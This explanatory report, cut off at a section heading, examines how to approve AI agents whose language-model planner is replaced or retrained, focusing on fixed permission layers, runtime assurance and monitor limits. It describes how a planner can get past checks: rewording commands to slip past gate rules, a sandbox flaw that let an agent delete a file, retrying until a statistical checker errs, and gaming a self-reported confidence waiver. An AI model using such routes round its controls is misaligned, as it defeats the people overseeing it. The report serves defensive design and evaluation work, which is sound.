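# Approving an AI system whose planner can be replaced or retrained

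## What is a governed system, and why does a changeable planner make it hard to approve?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and software carries them out in other computer systems, for instance by placing an order, changing a company's code or renewing a prescription. Language models misread requests and can follow instructions that a stranger has planted in a document, so designers often keep the model from acting directly by dividing the agent into parts. A planner, usually a language model, works out what to do and proposes an action. A permission layer, made of fixed rules and code, allows or refuses each proposal. An executor carries out the allowed actions, and it alone holds the passwords and keys they require. The permission layer and the executor form the fixed part. A governed system consists of a fixed part and a planner that can act only through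 it.

The division lets the owner replace the planner with a better or cheaper one and leave the rest alone. But if the approver tested the system with one planner and another now proposes the actions, it is unclear what the approval still covers.

Engineers use various names for the parts. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a planner that turns a request into a structured list of steps and may need no tools of its own, and an executor that works through the list. That executor can be a small language model, but in a governed system it is better thought of as ordinary code that stays the same when the planner changes. *HGC* (Majid, 2026) calls the changeable part the runtime and the lasting part the host, and says that "The runtime proposes what to do; the host decides what may happen". Nobody has yet built or measured the HGC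 design.

### One request, from proposal to action

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A pharmacy runs a refill agent that may renew a drug on a fixed list, refuse, or refer the request to a pharmacist. It handles 1,000 requests a day and wrongly renews 0.1% of them, or one a day.

Suppose a patient writes to renew lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. The planner reads the message and the pharmacy's record, checks whether anything has changed since the last prescription, and produces a structured proposal to renew this drug for this patient at this dose for 90 days. The proposal is a line of data, and the planner has no connection to the system that issues renewals, so nothing has happened outside the agent yet.

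The permission layer now checks the proposal against its rules. The drug must be on the list, the patient must have a current prescription at that dose, and the quantity must be within the limit. If a check fails, the layer refuses the proposal and the request goes to a pharmacist. This step uses no language model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes the same sequence and says its main strength is that clever or hostile wording cannot influence a checker that sits outside the model and always gives the same answer to the same input. The resulting guarantee, which the next section examines, covers which actions are authorised but not how well the planner chooses among them.

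If the proposal passes, the executor sends the renewal. In Majid's design, a decision covers one exact action, so if the planner alters the dose afterward, the altered proposal needs a new decision. Just before sending, the host checks the authority again and uses up a single-use right to send that request. If the connection then fails, the host records the outcome as unknown, since the order may have gone through and sending it again could give the patient a double supply. The host keeps these records, and a new planner inherits them, including any unresolved order.

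The one wrong renewal a day comes from a planner mistake that the permission layer's checks don't catch. For example, a patient may mention, halfway through a long message, that her lips swelled up last week. Such swelling is a known and dangerous reaction to lisinopril, and a pharmacist would stop the drug. A planner that misses the remark proposes a renewal as usual. The permission layer allows it because the drug is on the list, the prescription is current, and the quantity is within the limit. The executor then sends the renewal.

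Every wrong renewal in the example passes every rule. The rules limit the kinds of harm the agent can do, because no planner can make it issue a drug that isn't on the list. But how often a permitted renewal is wrong depends on the planner. A new planner with an error rate of 0.3% would make three wrong renewals a day instead of one, and the permission layer would not detect the increase. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) acknowledges the same limit in a much more elaborate design, which governs delegated action but does not claim to govern the model's behaviour.

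### What an approval is, and who gives it

An approval is a decision that a system may be used for a stated purpose. A regulator may give it, as with medical devices, or a certifier may give it after checking a product against a standard. Very often the responsible organisation approves the system internally, through its board or a risk committee.

The refill agent has a real counterpart in Utah, where the company Doctronic runs an AI service that renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. Despite the word "draft", the parties signed it in October 2025. For twelve months, the service may renew any of 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It must pass difficult cases to a doctor, and it may not start a new drug or alter a treatment. Doctors review every renewal for the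 first 250 patients before it goes out, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it goes out. From then on, they check a monthly sample of 5 to 10%. The agreement does not explain how Doctronic's software separates planning from permission, so the comparison with the invented agent rests on the task and the terms of use. Doctronic's service also operates on a far smaller scale. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites Doctronic's reports to the state, which show that the service received 2,317 requests from January through September and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them.

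Even here, it is hard to say who approved what. The office cannot act without the agency that regulates the industry in question (Utah Office of AI Policy, *Frequently Asked Questions*). Its page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says the office "has approved a new pilot program", but the agreement grants relief from certain rules and expressly disclaims any state approval of Doctronic's technology. Doctors on the state's medical licensing board had no part in the decision. The board's head told the Associated Press that its members learned of the programme from the news (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Eleven of the fourteen members asked the state to suspend it. The Utah Department of Commerce declined because, it said, a doctor was still reviewing every refill, and it added that other medical professionals had vetted the plan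 (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). For this report's purposes, the pilot counts as approved because a public body with the power to cancel it has decided that it may run for a stated use.

Approvals normally refer to a fixed version of a system because the evidence behind them comes from testing a particular planner with a particular set of rules. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to the current system. A June test of the refill agent may still be an accurate record in December but not apply to a planner introduced in November.

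The strictest approach is to tie the approval to one exact model file. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), which concerns AI in credit decisions, proposes identifying the model by a digest, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if the file does. The digest would be logged with every decision so that an examiner could tell which model made it. This part of the proposal is only a design, because the paper's simulation contained no model. American banks have little official guidance on this, since the model-risk guidance that regulators issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI.

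Utah's agreement with Doctronic is looser. It specifies the drugs, the workflow and the review schedule, but it refers to the planner only as Doctronic's "artificial intelligence technology" and names no model or version. In its plan, which is part of the agreement, Doctronic expects to use clinical outcomes to train the AI further. The agreement doesn't specify whether the count of 250 patients restarts when that happens.

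### Five ways a planner changes

The simplest way to change a planner is to replace it with another model. Majid observes that an organisation may switch providers from one month to the next because the new one is cheaper, more capable or better suited to its data rules. Owners commonly load the old instructions and memory onto the new model and expect it to be the same agent.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested that expectation in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They gave three openly available models the same role description, short record of past decisions and rules, and ran them 5,760 times through multiple-choice dilemmas from twelve regulated fields. In each run, they first asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then posed the dilemma, then challenged the answer. The model promised firm compliance in every run.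 After the challenge, Gemma kept to the rules in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Compliance therefore differed by 3.3 percentage points between Gemma and GLM and by about 2.5 between Gemma and DeepSeek, while GLM and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable.

The differences are small, and the one between Gemma and DeepSeek is barely statistically significant in a study that made many comparisons without correcting for them. A swap can also improve results, as one from GLM to Gemma would. The models had no permission layer around them, and the dilemmas were harder than a routine refill, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for a pharmacy. The models' promises matter more to an approver, because they show that asking the new planner whether it will follow the rules would have revealed nothing.

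Retraining or fine-tuning keeps the model but changes its weights, the numbers that training sets. The pharmacy might fine-tune its planner on a year of pharmacists' corrections to change only how it handles blood thinners. It is hard to get evidence that the change stays within that intention. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) reports no earlier method for producing such evidence about a language model on the traffic it actually serves, and offers a statistical certificate to provide it. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) states that "one checkpoint", a saved copy of the weights, "does not describe the next version". A good result for one round of training therefore doesn't show that the next will be good, even if the pharmacy follows the same recipe.

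A supplier can also update the planner without the pharmacy doing anything. The pharmacy rents its planner over the internet, and the supplier changes the model but keeps the same name. Kang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which found substantial differences in behaviour between successive versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Owners may not know when such an update happened, whereas they know the date of a replacement they chose themselves.

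Changing the instructions or retrieved material alters what the model reads but leaves its weights untouched. The pharmacy might, for example, rewrite the planner's standing orders or load a new edition of the drug guideline it consults. The effect depends on the model. When Kang and colleagues added the role description and the record of past decisions, Gemma's compliance rose by 5.8 points, while that of the other two models hardly changed. Instructions carefully tuned for one planner may therefore do little for its successor. Stored memory raises a similar problem. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) treats the memory store as part of the agent's behaviour and points out that a new model often inherits notes its predecessor wrote. If the new model reads them less well, the database still returns results and no error appears.

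Continual learning in use is the most awkward case for an approver because the changes have no release date. Shajari describes recent systems in which an agent revises its own prompts, skills and memory as it works. A refill agent that stored each pharmacist's corrections and consulted them the next morning would have a slightly different planner every day. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes looking up documents or adapting within a single session, which are part of a well-documented agent's normal operation, from updating the weights on users' data, which may have different legal consequences. A memory that grows for months is hard to classify because it lasts beyond a single session but leaves the weights unchanged.

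### The pace of change and the approver's dilemma

This matters mainly because planners are replaced much sooner than equipment such as X-ray machines. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, 2026, and introduced Claude Fable 5.2 five months later, on November 9. At that pace, a twelve-month agreement like Utah's would span two new releases from one supplier, not counting fine-tuning or edits to instructions.

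Suppose every planner change required full re-approval through a review like Utah's. Doctronic received about 257 requests a month. If each came from a different patient, doctors would need almost five months to review the 1,250 cases in the first two stages, and by then the supplier would have the next model ready. (Nonalgorithmic describes a separate count for each group of medicines, which would take longer still.) The agreement does not name the model behind Doctronic's service, so this compares only the speed of review with the speed of model releases, but it suggests why an owner under such a rule might keep an outdated planner or stop reporting small changes. A busier system would avoid the delay, but a review of that size could not reliably distinguish a planner from one twice as bad. The invented refill agent would receive 1,250 requests in a day and a quarter. At an error rate of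 0.1%, reviewers should expect to find about one wrong renewal among them, and at twice that rate, two or three.

Suppose instead that no change required re-approval. The approval documents would still have the same list of drugs, the same rules and the same signature. But after the planner had been replaced and fine-tuned, and its instructions edited a few times, the signature would be based on tests of a system no longer in use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* makes the related point that a provider that cannot detect and characterise drift in use cannot tell whether the system is still within the bounds of its original assessment.

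Regulators have begun to adopt approaches between the two extremes. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes health regulators as moving from one-off approval towards controlling changes over a product's life, including approving some changes in advance. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes making permission a continuing state that an authority can suspend when a system changes "beyond its approved scope". That scope is easy to write down for a list of drugs, but for a planner someone has to decide which differences in judgement fall within it, then find a way to measure them before the next model arrives.

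## What does a fixed permission layer guarantee whichever planner is used?

The refill agent's drug list limits the planner whether it is careful, careless or controlled by an attacker, so an owner might want the fixed part approved once and then change planners freely. An approver can confirm that the limit holds by reading and testing the checking code. That confirmation doesn't depend on the planner, so the approver doesn't need to repeat it when the supplier releases another model. The fixed part is also much easier to examine than the planner, because it is ordinary code, short enough to read, while the planner's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can check one by one.

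Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) write in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that the safety case "should attach to the gate, not to the generator", where the gate is the permission layer and the generator is the planner. To their knowledge, nobody had stated precisely when this works, and they show that one common way of building the gate stops it from working.

### The authorisation theorem

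*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, by Manish Bhattarai and Minh Vu of Los Alamos National Laboratory, turns the argument into a theorem. The designer first draws up a finite list of action types, which for the refill agent might be renew, refuse and refer to a pharmacist. Every parameter of an action has a type. A renewal needs a patient number, a drug code, a dose and a number of days, and a proposal with a sentence in the dose field fails at once. Policy rules then apply yes-or-no tests, such as whether the number of days is at most 90. Finally, an authorisation function, written σ, combines the results. Its inputs are the action, its parameters and the context, which includes the user's identity and can include the pharmacy's own records. Its output is a single verdict:

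σ(action, parameters, context) = allow or deny

The theorem requires that ordinary code implements σ correctly, that σ always returns the same verdict for the same input, and that every action has to pass through σ. Under those conditions, no sequence of language model outputs can make the system carry out an action that is missing from the list or that σ denies.

The planner's output can reach the outside world only through the executor, and the executor runs only what σ has allowed, so a denied action never runs. Because the theorem covers every possible sequence of outputs, it also covers every possible planner, including models not yet trained. The theorem is nearly true by definition, so almost all of an approver's work is checking whether a real system meets its conditions.

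Writing the same rules into the planner's instructions gives no such guarantee. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, told three commercial models to obtain approval before any dangerous operation, then asked them to rule on 150 cases, five times each. Together they let through 78.1% of the dangerous operations. This figure is pessimistic because Jing counts a request for confirmation as letting the operation through, assuming that an unsupervised agent would grant its own request. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, the models gave the same answer all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

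### Every action must pass the check

Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation. Suppose the pharmacy gives its planner a database login to read patients' records, but the login also allows writing. The planner can then create a renewal without going through the permission layer.

If the planner can act without going through the permission layer, even rarely, the guarantee depends on the planner again. Wan and colleagues show that if this happens with probability *p*, the chance of a violation is at least *p* times the rate at which the planner chooses unsafe actions. The permission layer doesn't control that rate, and a new planner may have a higher one.

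Finding all the routes takes detailed knowledge of the system. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule works only if its author has identified every way of sending a message, including ones "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

Many agents may have no declared limits to approve. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 6,145 configuration files for coding agents in public repositories and found that fewer than 1% declared any permission limits, compared with 33% of files that configure automated software builds. The figure for agents is only a rough indication, because it comes from an unreliable search that correctly identified only 31 files, and because some owners may enforce limits elsewhere.

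### The check must be correct

The permission layer's code has to implement its rules, and the rules have to express what their author meant. Jing's layer didn't meet the first requirement. Testing exposed four defects that design reviews had missed. In one, the layer approved a description of an action but didn't check the file that would run, so an agent could get approval and then swap the file. Another let an agent reuse an approval. A third made the code crash and treat the crash as a refusal, so two functions didn't work and the system looked safer than it was. Jing fixed all four and concludes that testing has to include attempts that actually execute.

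Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that designing the rules is "genuinely difficult". No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary sequence of actions is safe. They recommend conservative rules with explicit, recorded exceptions, and accept that such rules will sometimes block legitimate actions.

Instead of writing exact rules, some designers use a statistical test or a second language model to judge each proposal. Wan and colleagues warn about this pattern. If a checker wrongly allows 5% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, a planner that submits *k* different unsafe proposals has a 1 − 0.95^*k* chance of getting at least one through. That chance is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. If the errors always coincide, repetition makes no difference, but an approver would have to know that they do. A planner may keep submitting proposals without hostile intent, because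 many agents routinely retry after a refusal. A pharmacy could therefore keep the same checker, install a more persistent planner, and see more unsafe actions pass.

A fixed permission layer guarantees safety with any planner if every proposal it would allow in a given situation is safe. A list of permitted drugs meets this requirement for the rule it enforces, because the layer rejects an unlisted drug no matter how many times the planner proposes it.

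### The planner must not be able to alter the check

A planner with write access to the rules could change them, so Jing's design keeps the rules, the checking code and the log outside the area where the agent can write. Jing also stores digests of the code and rules outside that area, so an auditor can detect later changes.

A planner can also influence the check by supplying the information the check uses. Wan and colleagues give the example of a rule that waives verification when the planner reports high confidence. A planner that always reports high confidence would never face verification.

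The refill agent could have the same flaw, though less obviously. Suppose its designers add a "no new symptoms" box that the planner must tick before a renewal can pass. The permission layer can confirm that the box is ticked, but not that the patient is well. The theorem still holds, because no renewal goes out without a tick, but the protection depends on how accurately the planner reads the message. The dose check doesn't rely on that reading, because the layer compares the proposal with the pharmacy's own record. An approver can find out which rules will survive a planner change by tracing where each rule's inputs come from.

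### Simplex: an older solution to the same problem

Control engineers faced this problem in the 1990s. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory whose researchers had found a better production process. The line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control software had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. The Simplex architecture, which the three developed at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, lets engineers install new control software in a running plant even if the software contains errors.

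The plant's possible states fall into three groups. In operational states, the plant works normally. In mishap states, something breaks or someone gets hurt. Hazardous states lie between these two and provide a safety margin. A simple controller that engineers have verified serves as a backup while the complex new one runs the plant. A monitor rejects any command that could take the plant beyond what the simple controller can handle.

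Lui Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify and a slow one that has been verified. A small piece of verified code lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the items instead. The result is correct whatever replaces the fast program, and Sha notes that the replacement could even be a human.

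Sorting is an unusually favourable case because a quick check can fully determine whether an answer is right. No such check exists for a refill. Flight control has the same difficulty, since a monitor often can't tell whether a command is the right one. Simplex gets around this by checking only whether the aircraft would remain recoverable. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main controller and a simpler secondary one derived from the Boeing 747's, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can stabilise.

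The idea, now called runtime assurance, has since become an aviation standard. The standards body ASTM first published the standard in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and revised it as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The untrusted part, which may be a neural network, is called the "complex function". A safety monitor checks the aircraft, the complex function, or both. If it detects misbehaviour, it triggers a switch to a recovery function, which might land the aircraft or return it to level flight.

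ASTM also lists as a benefit of the standard that a designer can upgrade the complex function after certification while keeping further changes to the approval to a minimum. This is the closest established precedent for approving a fixed part and letting the planner change, although an upgrade may still require some further review.

The fixed components must meet certain requirements to justify this treatment. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including specialists from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains two of them. If a failure of the complex function could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the level of assurance that the complex function itself would have needed. The aircraft must also have, at every point in its intended range of operation, both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that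 can keep it safe. Where either is missing, the designer must supply it or exclude that part of the range from the approved use.

### The condition in formal terms

Let *S* be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely. Let *f*(*x*, *a*) be the state that follows when the system is in state *x* and takes action *a*. The monitor follows one rule:

allow *a* in state *x* only if *f*(*x*, *a*) is in *S*; otherwise use the fallback

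If the system starts in *S*, it stays there, whichever planner chooses among the allowed actions. The monitor allows an action only after checking that it leads to another state in *S*, and the engineers defined *S* so that the fallback also keeps the system in it.

This version assumes that the monitor has exact information about the current state and can predict the next one. Wan and colleagues relax those assumptions. They call an action viable if it breaks no safety requirement and leaves the fallback usable. At each step *t*, the gate works out a set of actions it will allow, and α*ₜ* is an upper limit on the probability that this set contains any action that isn't viable. A further term, η, is the risk that the safety analysis behind the fallback is itself wrong. Over *T* steps, they prove that

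probability of a violation ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α*ₜ* (summed up to *t* = *T*) + η

For example, if the refill agent handled 1,000 requests a day with a one-in-a-million risk on each, the limit for the day would be 0.1% plus η. The same limit applies to every planner, even if someone replaces the planner halfway through the day. The classic Simplex design, with exact information and an exact switching rule, is the special case in which every α is zero, so the limit is just η.

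In this analysis, a poor planner reduces performance because more of its proposals fall outside the allowed set and the fallback takes over more often. But the proof assumes that engineers know which actions are viable in each state and have a fallback they can trust. Wan and colleagues don't try to supply either.

### What software agents often lack

For an aircraft, engineers can describe *S* with quantities such as altitude and speed, and use the laws of motion to predict what a command will do. They have no comparable equations for a software agent that edits contracts or answers customers, because its state includes what other people will do with the document or the reply. *S* therefore has no clear boundary, and designers commonly replace it with a list of permitted actions, which is easier to write but doesn't define which resulting situations are safe.

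*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, argues that no single layer of checks could be enough even in principle, because three things become checkable at different stages: whether the plan matches the user's intention, whether the environment is as the plan assumes, and whether the action is physically achievable. The third matters more for robots than for pharmacies, but the second applies to the refill agent, since a doctor may cancel a prescription between the permission check and the renewal.

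The fallback can be just as hard to define. An aircraft has a ready alternative to a blocked command, but blocking a software action often leaves the task unfinished. If an agent has withdrawn money from one account and the permission layer blocks the deposit into another, stopping there isn't safe. *Soteria* (2026) points out that existing monitors check actions against specifications but offer no verified way to recover after a refusal. Its method makes and verifies a plan before the agent uses any tool, so that the executor has approved alternatives if a call fails. When the system can't verify a whole plan, though, it goes ahead with the best partly verified one, which is a weaker fallback than Simplex requires.

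The refill agent is better placed than most because it can refer a request to a pharmacist, but a referral is safe only if the pharmacist responds in time. A patient who has run out of insulin can't wait, unlike one who still has two weeks of blood pressure tablets. Under the aviation standard's test, the approved use should exclude cases where waiting could cause harm, unless the pharmacy guarantees a response time.

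Researchers still treat Simplex as the model to adapt. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses it as the basis for supervising machines with learned components. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting it to language-model agents an open question, because these agents fail by making reasoning errors and ignoring protocols, while the older methods dealt with hardware faults and explicit logic errors. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of language models that advise industrial operators, borrows the separation between proposing and permitting actions but explicitly does not claim Simplex's formal guarantees.

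### What a monitor can enforce

No monitor can enforce every rule. Schneider considered mechanisms that observe a program's steps and halt it just before a step that would break a rule. Such a mechanism has a record only of what has happened so far, so it cannot enforce rules that depend on what the program will do later or would have done with different inputs.

Schneider proved that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Whether a run of the program breaks such a rule must depend on that run alone. Nothing that happens later can undo a violation, and every violation must become apparent after a finite number of steps. The converse is false, because there are safety properties that no monitor can enforce.

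| Rule for the refill agent | Can a monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never renew a drug that isn't on the list | Yes | The forbidden step is identifiable before it happens |
| Never send an outside email after opening a confidential record | Yes, if the monitor keeps a record of earlier steps | The verdict depends only on the past |
| Answer every request eventually | No | However long the wait, an answer could still come |
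| Answer every request within an hour | No | The monitor can halt the agent but not the clock |
| Keep wrong renewals below 0.1% | No | Later correct renewals could bring the rate back down |

The email rule closely follows an example of Schneider's. It matters for agents because many permission systems judge each request separately, and Tallam points out that such systems can't express a rule that forbids an outside transmission only because of something the agent read earlier. Schneider's result shows that this limitation comes from the systems' design and that a monitor with memory can overcome it.

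Secrecy is harder to enforce exactly, because whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, which also blocks some harmless messages. Bhattarai and Vu label confidential data and block any transfer of it to a less trusted destination.

Good choices fall outside Schneider's class for two reasons. First, they include doing things as well as avoiding them. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid for a service, and a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else first but can't make the seller deliver. Similarly, a planner that refused every refill would break none of the pharmacy's prohibitions. Slides titled *Science of Security Historical Perspective* list "every request is serviced" as another policy a monitor can't enforce. Second, an error rate is an average,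 and the slides also list an average running time as something a monitor can't enforce.

Basin et al. (2012) describe later research on monitors that can insert or suppress actions as well as halt a program. A permission layer of this kind could send an overdue request to a pharmacist. It would still need a rule for what to insert, and the pharmacy turned to a language model because it is hard to write a rule for the right answer to any patient's message.

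The other reason is that the permission layer may lack the information a rule depends on. "Never renew lisinopril for a patient whose lips have swollen" has the form of a safety property, since the wrong renewal is a single identifiable step. But the permission layer receives the same inputs whether or not the patient mentioned swelling, so it can't enforce this rule.

A second theorem by Wan and colleagues shows how much this costs. Take two situations that call for different decisions. Let α be the probability that the gate allows the action when it is unsafe, and β the probability that it blocks the action when it is safe. Let δ measure how well the gate's information distinguishes the two situations, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Then

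α + β + δ ≥ 1

For the two lisinopril patients, δ is 0. If the layer lets through 99% of renewals for patients who are well, β is 0.01, so α must be at least 0.99, which means the layer will let through at least 99% of the dangerous renewals that a planner proposes. No rule can do better with the same information. The designers could make the layer refuse all lisinopril renewals, or they could give it more information, for instance by having every patient answer a fixed question about swelling before the planner is involved. A truthful answer would raise δ and make the fixed part responsible for that one danger. The planner would still be responsible for every danger that the designers didn't think to ask about.

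### What one implementation achieved

Jing built and measured a permission layer. The system has four roles: a planner, a policy gate, an executor, and an auditor that reviews the log. The gate can allow an action, deny it, or ask a human. Each approval is valid only once and only for the exact content the gate examined. The implementation has 1,635 lines of code and 17 rules, which supports the claim that a fixed part can be small enough to review.

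Jing tested eight versions of the system on the benchmark's 313 cases, which range from routine office work to attempts to get round the rules. With no protection, 98.3% of the workable attempts succeeded. A simple gate reduced that to 43.6%, and the full set of roles and checks reduced it to 30.8%. Adding a sandbox, an operating-system feature that restricts which files a program can change, reduced it to 7.7% (9 of 117 attempts).

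These results don't contradict the authorisation theorem, which concerns actions that the check denies. Most of Jing's cases are free-form computer commands, which can express the same forbidden action in many ways. The rules didn't cover some of these ways, so the check allowed actions that the rules' author meant to forbid. The refill agent avoids much of this problem because its planner can only fill in a few fields. Jing also tested a version that accepted only structured proposals. In that version, 4 of 18 attempts (22.2%) succeeded, but the sample is too small to compare this rate with the others.

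An approver who reviewed only the gate and its rules would miss the sandbox, which stopped three-quarters of the remaining attempts. The 7.7% comes from a model of the sandbox's behavior, so Jing also tested the real sandbox. In 66 informative trials, five attempts took effect, or 7.6%. The match is less reassuring than it looks, because those five were not the five the model had predicted. One exposed a real vulnerability in the sandbox, which let the agent delete a file on a different drive.

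Jing reports that the protected system completed 43 of 54 legitimate tasks (79.6%) and refused the other 11. On review, Jing found that five of the refused tasks only read information, and the model of the sandbox had wrongly treated them as attempts to write. The real sandbox would not refuse them, so the corrected figure is 48 of 54 (88.9%). The other six refusals were real. Most of the refusals occurred because the gate permitted work in folders where the sandbox did not allow writing. The gate by itself refused none of the 54 tasks.

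The corrected figure is the better estimate, but it comes from a small sample. Jing's 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate is 5.2% to 22.2%, which implies a completion rate of about 78% to 95%. Bhattarai and Vu proposed that such a system should let no forbidden action through and block fewer than 5% of legitimate ones. Jing's system missed both targets, though on a benchmark that Bhattarai and Vu didn't design.

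The experiment also did not test the effect of changing the planner. The gate is not told which model produced a proposal, so it gives the same verdict on the same proposal under the same rules whichever planner is in use. But the benchmark supplied the proposed actions from a fixed list. The 7.7% is a share of Jing's list of attempts, and a different planner could propose more or fewer actions of the kind that slipped through. Jing leaves a comparison of planners to future work.

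## What can go wrong when the planner changes and the permissions do not?

The permission layer's guarantee covers only forbidden actions, so it does not rule out harm done through permitted ones. Bhattarai and Vu give the example of a user who has permission to send email and sends something harmful.

Changing the planner can cause harm in at least five ways, even if the new planner never exceeds its permissions. It may choose worse among the allowed actions, combine them badly, supply false data to the rules, fail to act, or sway the people whose approval the rules require.

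### A worse choice among allowed actions

Suppose the pharmacy's refill agent handles 1,000 requests a day, and its planner wrongly renews 0.1% of them. If the pharmacy switches to a planner that wrongly renews 0.2%, wrong renewals rise from one a day to two, or 365 more a year, while the permission log shows no violation. Someone would have to read a great many patients' messages to find the extra mistakes.

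The pharmacy could install this planner after a test that made it look like an improvement. Researchers use the term negative flip for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the rate as

negative flip rate = probability that the new model is wrong, given that the old one was right

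On a typical day, the old planner makes one wrong renewal and handles 999 requests without one. Suppose the new planner corrects 80% of the old planner's mistakes but has a negative flip rate of 0.18%. Then

expected wrong renewals = (0.2 × 1) + (0.0018 × 999) ≈ 2

If the pharmacy tested the new planner on its file of past mistakes, it would find four out of five corrected. But nearly all the new mistakes are on requests that the old planner handled well, and the file contains none of those. Because a new planner can make mistakes on different requests, it may harm different patients even if the error rate is unchanged.

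Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that would predict flips, the problems an old model solved but its successor fails. Candidates included low confidence on the new model's part and a large shift in its answer. They tested small open models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. In one set of programming problems, the old models had solved between 43 and 125, depending on the update, and their successors failed 10 to 17 of those. No single signal predicted the flips across all tasks and updates, so an owner can't yet rely on a simple one to find the patients whom an upgrade puts at risk.

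### A harmful sequence of allowed actions

Suppose a company's purchasing agent may pay suppliers up to $500 at a time, and the company wants it to spend no more than $1,000 a day. The old planner paid one invoice a day, so nobody wrote the daily limit into the rules. A new planner clears a backlog by making three payments of $400 in one day. The permission layer checks each payment separately, so it allows all three, and the agent spends $1,200.

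*Securing Agentic AI* (2026) describes a case in which an agent brings forward several hospital discharges. Each discharge is justified on its own, but together they violate the observation period the care pathway requires.

A check that keeps a record of past actions can handle the payments. It stores the day's total, *s*, and applies one rule to each new payment, *a*:

allow *a* only if *s* + *a* ≤ 1,000; then add *a* to *s*

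The total is $400 after the first payment and $800 after the second. The third would bring it to $1,200, so the layer refuses it. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) reports a test of this difference with 500 synthetic requests. A check without memory approved all 500, which follows directly from the test's design, because each request was valid on its own. A version with the same scoring and thresholds, plus a record of earlier requests, approved two.

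This simple rule works only if the people who wrote it decided that the daily total mattered, set the limit, and listed every action that spends money. If the agent can issue refunds or buy gift cards and the list omits them, the total will be too low. The rule must also define the period, because under a limit that resets at midnight the agent can spend $1,000 at 11:50 p.m. and another $1,000 twenty minutes later. If two agents draw on the same budget, they need a shared total. If a lost connection leaves the outcome of a payment unknown, the payment must count as spent until someone confirms whether it went through.

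The planner must not be able to change the record, just as it must not be able to change the rules. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a design in which the enforcing layer records what it observes and does not rely on an agent's unsupported account. If one agent looks up a phone number in a contacts list and another later puts it in an email, the layer can recognise the number without asking either agent where it came from.

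A fixed spending limit suits an agent with one job, but the right limit for a general assistant depends on the request. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to refund whoever sent the user money last week. Nobody can specify the recipient or the amount until the agent has read the transactions. Sapien, a system built at Google, can require the agent to list the transactions first and then allow it to pay only a sender and an amount that appear in them. A language model writes these rules for each task using only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so a planted instruction in an email can't influence the rules.

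Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the planner and checked whether Sapien's rules would still permit the attack. The rules blocked 93–95% of attacks on one benchmark and 62–85% on another with longer tasks, where they blocked twice as many as a plain list of permitted tools. Sapien therefore limits even a hostile planner much of the time. But it also puts a second language model inside the permission layer, and an update to that model could change the rules even if the planner stays the same. An approver who relied on Sapien would have to track changes to both.

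Some harmful sequences of actions have no running total that the permission layer could check. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) mentions an agent that gradually weakens a system's configuration through a series of permitted edits. Detecting such a pattern may require a statistical judgement about the agent's behaviour. If so, the permission layer would lose the certainty that made it attractive.

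### False data passed to a correct rule

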